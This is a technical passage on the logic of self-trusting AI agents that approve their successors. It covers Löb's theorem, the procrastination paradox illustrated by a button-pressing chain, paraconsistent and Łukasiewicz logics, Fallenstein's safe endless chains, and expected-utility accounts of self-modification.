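1. For every n, Prov(κ₁ ≠ n). The first n + 1 of the new axioms give κ₁ = κₙ₊₂ + n + 1, which is greater than n. Arithmetic can prove that this works for every n.
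2. For every n, □(κ₁ ≠ n). Assertible soundness.
3. □(for every n, κ₁ ≠ n). The axiom for "every".
4. □(0 = 1). κ₁ is itself one of the numbers that "every n" covers, so the sentence in line 3 implies κ₁ ≠ κ₁.

From here the agent can derive □G for any goal G, since 0 = 1 implies G. Capture adds boxes one at a time, and by induction the agent reaches κ₁ of them. So it is a theorem that *every* action leads to G with κ₁ boxes in front. The first agent and every later one may therefore build any successor, or build none and set the registers to 1 and 7 itself.

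The cause is the same as with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". In both cases the base is consistent but not true of the ordinary numbers, and assertible soundness then yields □(0 = 1). The axiom for "every" solved the third puzzle because it combines separate results about each number into one result about all of them. Here it combines "κ₁ is not 0", "κ₁ is not 1" and so on into an absurdity that does not follow from any finite number of these sentences.

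Dropping the axiom for "every" wouldn't fix the construction, because capture alone leads to the same problem. Since κ₁ is a number, κ₁ = n for some n. Capture then gives □(κ₁ = n), and line 2 gives □(κ₁ ≠ n). The parent can't drop line 2 either, because it needs assertible soundness for the whole system in which its successor reasons, including the axioms about the constants.

If we keep only the first thousand constants, ordinary numbers satisfy the axioms again, but the result is still a finite chain. The other option is to keep an unspecified number of boxes without letting the system prove that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. The parent then has no general proof that a box is left for the next successor. Weaver told MIRI of a preference for "parametric polymorphism", a classical construction by Benja Fallenstein that also uses an unspecified number but has no axioms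 placing it above every ordinary number.

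## Endless chains of successors and the problem of postponement

Weaver's endless chain fails because its axioms can't all be true of the ordinary numbers. Even if that were fixed, a second problem would remain, and it affects any chain in which every agent can approve the next. Each agent may have a proof that it can leave the work to its successor, in which case nobody does the work.

### The button

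Yudkowsky named this problem the procrastination paradox in one of the notes listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version. The goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. At each step an agent either presses it or waits, and if it waits, an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have found an argument that someone presses it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

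In the agents that Fallenstein and Soares describe, a search program, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default. The agent checks the proof. If the proof is missing or faulty, the agent performs the default, which here is to press.

Let Gₙ be "some agent presses at step n or later". Under the proof-based action rule, agent n may wait once it has proved "if agent n waits, then Gₙ". It can reason about agent n + 1 as follows:

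1. If agent n + 1 waits, it has proved "if agent n + 1 waits, then Gₙ₊₁". This follows from its design.
2. What it has proved is true. *Self-trust.*
3. So if it waits, Gₙ₊₁ holds. *Detachment*, with a second use of the premise that it waits.
4. If it presses, Gₙ₊₁ holds at once.
5. It either presses or waits. *Excluded middle.*
6. So Gₙ₊₁ holds, and agent n may wait.

This is the parent's argument about the registers, except that the default now achieves the goal. The parent could conclude only "success or no change", because a successor that did nothing left the registers at 0, whereas this agent can prove the goal itself.

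In classical logic, line 2 makes the system inconsistent. The usual set theory, ZFC, doesn't prove line 2, so the first agent can't use this argument and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle from Löb's theorem as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A machine's default action can determine whether it postpones forever. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that this is better than carrying on as it is. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it can't prove this, because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent, in which case carrying on might happen to lead it to accept the best possible policy. The same problem arises with the button. Suppose a machine waits by default and presses only after proving that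 otherwise nobody will ever press. It would have to prove that no later version finds a proof of the same kind. That would amount to proving its own system consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it never presses, even though it trusts nobody.

### The button in LP and K3

(The derivations about the button from here on have no published source, except where one is named.)

LP rejects detachment, which line 3 uses, but the argument can do without it. In LP, "if agent n waits, then Gₙ" means "agent n doesn't wait, or Gₙ". An agent that doesn't wait presses, which makes Gₙ true, so the whole statement amounts to Gₙ. If we describe agent n as waiting exactly when Gₙ is provable, "agent n presses" becomes ¬□Gₙ, and three lines are enough:

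1. ¬□Gₙ or Gₙ. This is LP's form of self-trust.
2. Gₙ. The first half of line 1 says that agent n presses, so Gₙ follows from either half.
3. □Gₙ, by necessitation, so agent n waits.

The same argument applies to every n, so no agent presses. The stricter rule, which requires a proof of both the action and the goal, doesn't help, because "agent n waits" and Gₙ are both theorems. Ripley's logic without cut has the same theorems as LP, so agents that use it wait too.

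If we treat "agent n waits" as a separate sentence that is merely equivalent to □Gₙ, LP blocks the argument, because □Gₙ may be both true and false while Gₙ and "agent n presses" are only false. But in the merged arithmetic, this wording again makes no difference. If agent n pressed, that would be a truth about a computation and therefore a theorem. Gₙ would then also be a theorem, and agent n would have waited. Agents do better if they need a proof that Gₙ is *only* true before they wait. With □ written into Gₙ and all the relevant codes past the threshold, Gₙ is a glut, so there is no such proof and the first agent presses.

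K3 keeps detachment but lacks line 5. An agent using it can still have self-trust as a rule that lets it infer φ from □φ. If we build up "provable" in stages without that line, as Kripke did for "true", every Gₙ is a gap, neither true nor false. No search for a proof succeeds, so the first agent presses. Because pressing is the default, the shortage of proofs is harmless here, though it was dangerous for the plant with the noon deadline.

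Adding "agent n presses or waits" as an axiom for every n has a worse result in K3 than in LP. The system then proves that Gₙ holds for every n. It can also prove that each agent will find this proof, and therefore that every agent waits. That contradicts G₀, and a contradiction entails everything in K3.

Willard's weak arithmetic is a harder case. It keeps classical logic, and one version has self-trust for claims of the form "some number passes this check". "Some agent presses" has this form if each agent searches for a limited time. But if the system's axioms are true, the agents can't all wait, because their proofs that someone presses would then prove something false. So some agent in the chain must fail to find the proof in time. This can happen because the proof has to describe the successor's time limit, and describing a large limit takes a long proof in a system without multiplication.

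### Every successor safe, some successor unsafe

Without contraction, the six lines don't prove Gₙ₊₁. The case split uses ⊕, the weaker "or", and each case ends in Gₙ₊₁. The agent therefore gets only Gₙ₊₁ ⊕ Gₙ₊₁, and it can't merge the two copies without contraction.

The logic of Jan Łukasiewicz shows how this can be consistent. A sentence may have any value from 0 to 1, and we may assert it only if its value is 1. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A. The value of A ⊕ B is the sum of the two values, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. The value of "for some n, A(n)" is the smallest number that none of the values of the A(n) exceeds. If "provable" behaves like "true", so that □φ has the same value as φ, we can give every Gₙ the value ½. Then Gₙ ⊕ Gₙ has the value 1 and may be asserted, but Gₙ may not be asserted. The agent has no proof that it can wait, so it presses.

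A different chain causes trouble, however. Let λ be the sentence "some successor is unsafe", and define the successors' behavior by two clauses, using a truth predicate that obeys the truth schema:

- "Successor 1 is unsafe" has the same value as "not λ".
- "Successor n + 1 is unsafe" has the same value as "successor n is unsafe ⊕ not λ".

Suppose λ had the value 0.9. Then "successor 1 is unsafe" would have the value 0.1, "successor 2 is unsafe" 0.2, and "successor 10 is unsafe" 1. But if any successor is unsafe to degree 1, λ has the value 1, which contradicts the assumption. Any other value below 1 leads to the same contradiction, so λ must have the value 1. "Not λ" then has the value 0, and adding 0 to itself any number of times gives 0. So for every n, "successor n is unsafe" has the value 0 and "successor n is safe" has the value 1.

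The theory therefore contains "successor 1 is safe", "successor 2 is safe" and so on, together with "some successor is unsafe". Logicians call a theory *omega-inconsistent* if, for some property, it proves that some number has the property and also proves, for each number separately, that the number lacks it. Such a theory can still be consistent, because a contradiction would need all the infinitely many theorems at once. But it can't be true of the ordinary numbers. Its models must also contain infinitely large numbers, and the unsafe successor is always one of them.

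Greg Restall discovered in 1992 that arithmetic with a truth predicate is omega-inconsistent in Łukasiewicz's logic. Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson showed in 2000 that a theory of this kind can be consistent all the same, and in 2013 Andrew Bacon traced the problem to a strengthened form of Curry's paradox that also affects other logics. (The successors are an adaptation made here.)

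No machine could follow the two clauses, because they refer to the truth of λ and not to proofs. But a parent whose language contains the truth predicate also uses this theory to reason about everything else. It can't treat a theorem that some agent will press the button as evidence that one will. It also can't wait for a proof that *every* successor is safe before approving a chain like this one, because the theory refutes that claim even though it proves every instance of it.

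### Postponing with κ boxes

In Weaver's endless chain, where a box means "assertible", agent i may act once it has proved that its action leads to G with κᵢ boxes in front. It approves its successor using the four lines that turn the successor's κᵢ₊₁ boxes into κᵢ. If G is "some agent presses", the same four lines let agent i wait. Weaver has to assume that the successor will act in some way, but here that is guaranteed because the successor is designed to either press or wait. So every agent may wait. This system permits every action anyway, because it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, but the four lines don't use that result or the axiom for "every" that led to it. A repaired version would therefore still let every agent wait if it gave each one an extra box.

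With nine boxes, the agents can wait at most nine times. The next agent has no boxes left, so it has to prove G itself, and it can do this by pressing. Weaver proved that a sound base never yields a false arithmetical sentence with any ordinary number of boxes in front, so the agents don't all wait. The theorem doesn't cover κ₁ boxes, since κ₁ is larger than every ordinary number.

### Which proved goals are reached

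A reader of the 2015 draft asked, with this paradox in mind, when a proved goal is really achieved. In a classical system that contains basic arithmetic, the answer depends on the form of the goal.

| Goal | Is a proof enough in a consistent classical system? | In the merged arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses within 50 steps | yes | yes, if the whole calculation stays below the threshold |
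| The plant never overheats | yes | no |
| Someone presses at some step | no | no |

In the first two rows, as with the plant, a finite calculation would refute a false claim. No finite calculation can refute "someone presses at some step", because there is always another step to check, so a consistent system may prove this claim even if no one ever presses.

The reader also wanted a paraconsistent agent to do better than a classical agent whose system is inconsistent. It can do so with the registers, but with the button both agents wait forever if we describe waiting as □Gₙ.

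### Trust that runs out

The simplest classical chain uses a different system for each agent. Fallenstein and Soares let T₀ be ZFC and obtain each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, and so on down to T₀. These systems are consistent if ZFC plus a certain axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. The agents can put off pressing the button seven times, after which the agent that reasons in T₀ has no successor it can trust and presses it. They can also rewrite themselves only seven times, a limit Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

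Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence of systems never ends, and each system proves that everything the next one proves is true. According to Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013), these systems are consistent, but not all their theorems are true. For example, if agent n in the button problem reasons in the nth system, the six-line argument applies to every agent, so nobody presses the button, although the first system proves that somebody does. If the searches have time limits, the first system can also check by calculation that agent 1 waits, that agent 2 waits, and so on, so it is omega-inconsistent even though its logic is classical.

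The same problem arises for any endless sequence of systems that a program can list, if each system contains basic arithmetic and proves trust in the next for claims of the form "some number passes this check". If all their theorems of this form were true, agents that used these systems would have to press the button at some point, but by the six lines they never do. So at least one of these theorems is false. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the related result that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories, each of which is 2-consistent (a stronger property than consistency) and proves the 2-consistency of the next. They study whether such sequences exist for other degrees of consistency if we allow sequences that no program can list, and find that the answer depends partly on how one presents the sequence.

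According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Those that trust their future selves without such a reason tend to be consistent, but they believe falsehoods and put tasks off forever.

Fallenstein (2013), in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, illustrates the difficulty with a parable. A mathematician cites a surprising theorem and says that her thesis advisor proved it. The advisor relied on her own advisor, who relied on his, and so on without end, in a world with an infinite past. Each has carefully checked that the previous person accepts only what has been proved, and therefore counts as having proved the theorem, but nobody ever proved it directly. Fallenstein concludes that something has to decrease along any acceptable chain, so that after finitely many links the chain reaches someone who proved the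 theorem directly.

The quantity that decreases can be a count of nested claims of provability instead of the strength of the system. Under a relaxed action rule that Weaver suggested, an agent may act after proving that the action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. If a theorem prover outputs that a statement is "provable" 1,584 times over, the agent can use the statement with a count of 1,585. But if the prover applies the relaxed rule without reporting the count, the agent can't use its results, because the agent knows only that *some* count is right.

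If we drop the count and let an agent accept whatever another agent with the same standard accepts, we return to the circular standard, which by Löb's theorem permits every action, including waiting forever. Another way to weaken trust is to let the agent infer from a proof of the goal only the goal moved one step later. This rule is inconsistent if it applies to all sentences, because it would take us from "some number equals 0" to "some number plus 1 equals 0". If it applies only to "someone presses at some step", it changes nothing, because pressing one step later is still pressing at some step.

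### Two endless chains that are safe

Fallenstein, in work done with Paul Christiano, found an endless sequence whose theorems are all true, by asking for less trust. The system Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one more axiom:

> If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Tₙ can check whether n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, the check shows that it doesn't, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this works for every n, because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent.

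To show that the systems are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that codes a proof of a contradiction. For this n, the "if" part of the extra axiom is false, so Tₙ proves nothing beyond Peano arithmetic. The system before it amounts to Peano arithmetic with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these systems are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

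If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀. The later systems are consistent too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

For goals that must hold at every step, a parent can trust its successor's proofs if it can prove that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the plant never overheats, but the plant overheated at some hour. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that it overheated, which would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can infer that the plant never overheats. The same argument covers the registers, where the goal is a finite calculation. A parent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁, and the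 chain can continue without end in classical logic. But if the successor proves that someone will eventually press the button, the parent can't infer that someone will, so the proof doesn't justify waiting.

Each system is weaker than the one before it, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself. But logicians measure the strength of a system by an infinite number called its proof-theoretic ordinal, and a sequence of such ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the systems have the same strength by this measure.

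Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that collect rewards. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights shrink over time so that their sum is finite. The agent has to prove that an action scores at least as well as the default. This means that for every pair of steps T and T′, the action's score up to T plus all the weight remaining after T is at least the default's score up to T′. This claim has the form "every pair of numbers passes this check", so the agent can trust its successor's proof of it. If the button earns a reward at every step after someone presses it, waiting loses some of that reward, and a consistent system can't prove otherwise.

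The other safe chain is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which uses a single system for all the agents. The system has a constant κ for an unspecified ordinary number, and the goal is to be safe for κ steps. In a simplified version, the trust axioms state that if the system proves φ(κ) and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose the successor has proved that its action keeps the plant safe for κ steps. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can infer that the plant will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Adding the parent's own step brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the parent meets the same standard as the successor, and the chain can go on forever.

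All the theorems of this system hold whichever ordinary number κ is. If κ is 0, the trust axioms demand nothing, so all the axioms are true and so are the theorems. If the theorems hold when κ is 5, the trust axioms are true when κ is 6, because they then require only that the theorems hold for 5. The same step works for every number. Since "the plant is safe for κ steps" holds for every value of κ, the plant is safe at every step. (This argument and the next paragraph are worked out here for the simplified version.)

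The system proves that *if* κ is greater than 0, the system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem it therefore can't prove that κ is greater than 0, and this stops postponement. From the successor's proof that someone will press the button, the agent can infer only that if κ is greater than 0, someone will. If it accepted this weaker conclusion as its standard, the next agent back would get only "if κ is greater than 1, someone will", and so on. The agent never gets the conclusion it needs to wait. A note in MIRI's 2013 list discusses a drawback, the loss of mathematical strength in one formalisation of the idea.

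### Expected utility in place of proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this by asking when an agent that maximises expected utility would prefer to rewrite itself. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's utility depends only on outward behavior, not on whether the agent rewrites itself. Any policy that involves rewriting then has the same utility as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in a single calculation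 doesn't have to trust anyone.

The other version chooses one response at a time. This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assuming that whenever one policy is at least as good as another overall, each of its responses also looks at least as good individually. The result then follows, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

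Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

- A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further rewrite.
- A rewrite is worth as much as an act that looks the same from outside, given that the agent would make the forced response anyway.
- If the agent makes the other choice by maximising over both choices together, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair of choices.
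- The agent is certain that the other choice which looks best alone is also part of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it chooses by this decision theory, though it need not know which action it will choose.

The first two assumptions imply that a rewrite is worth no more than the best pair of choices that involves no rewriting now. The other three imply that the agent expects to do at least that well if it leaves the other choice to itself. So again it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This time it needn't predict its own later action, which it may be unable to do, just as the parent couldn't predict whether its successor would choose 2 and 6 or 6 and 2. The appendix proves the same conclusion from slightly different assumptions about maximising and coordination.

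Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The assumption also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which leads back to problems of self-reference. For a more realistic agent with limited time to calculate, they want to use logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before working them out. But the early probabilities in that theory can be almost anything, so an agent that relies on them to make commitments may make foolish ones. Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about how to fix this.

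They also expect some limits on self-modification to remain in more realistic theorems. An agent can't learn from experience whether an infinite chain of rewrites is a good idea, because it never sees the end of the chain.

The theorems are about rewriting, so they don't exclude endless waiting. Suppose the button is worth 1 whenever someone presses it, and each agent believes that its successors settle ties by tossing a fair coin. Each agent is then certain that someone will eventually press, so pressing and waiting both have an expected utility of 1. If all the agents in fact settle ties by waiting, nobody presses. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Christiano and others, which also used probabilities to avoid Löb's theorem, suffers from the paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof. In the coin-toss example, a small discount removes the tie. If pressing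 a step later is worth 0.99, the first agent presses.
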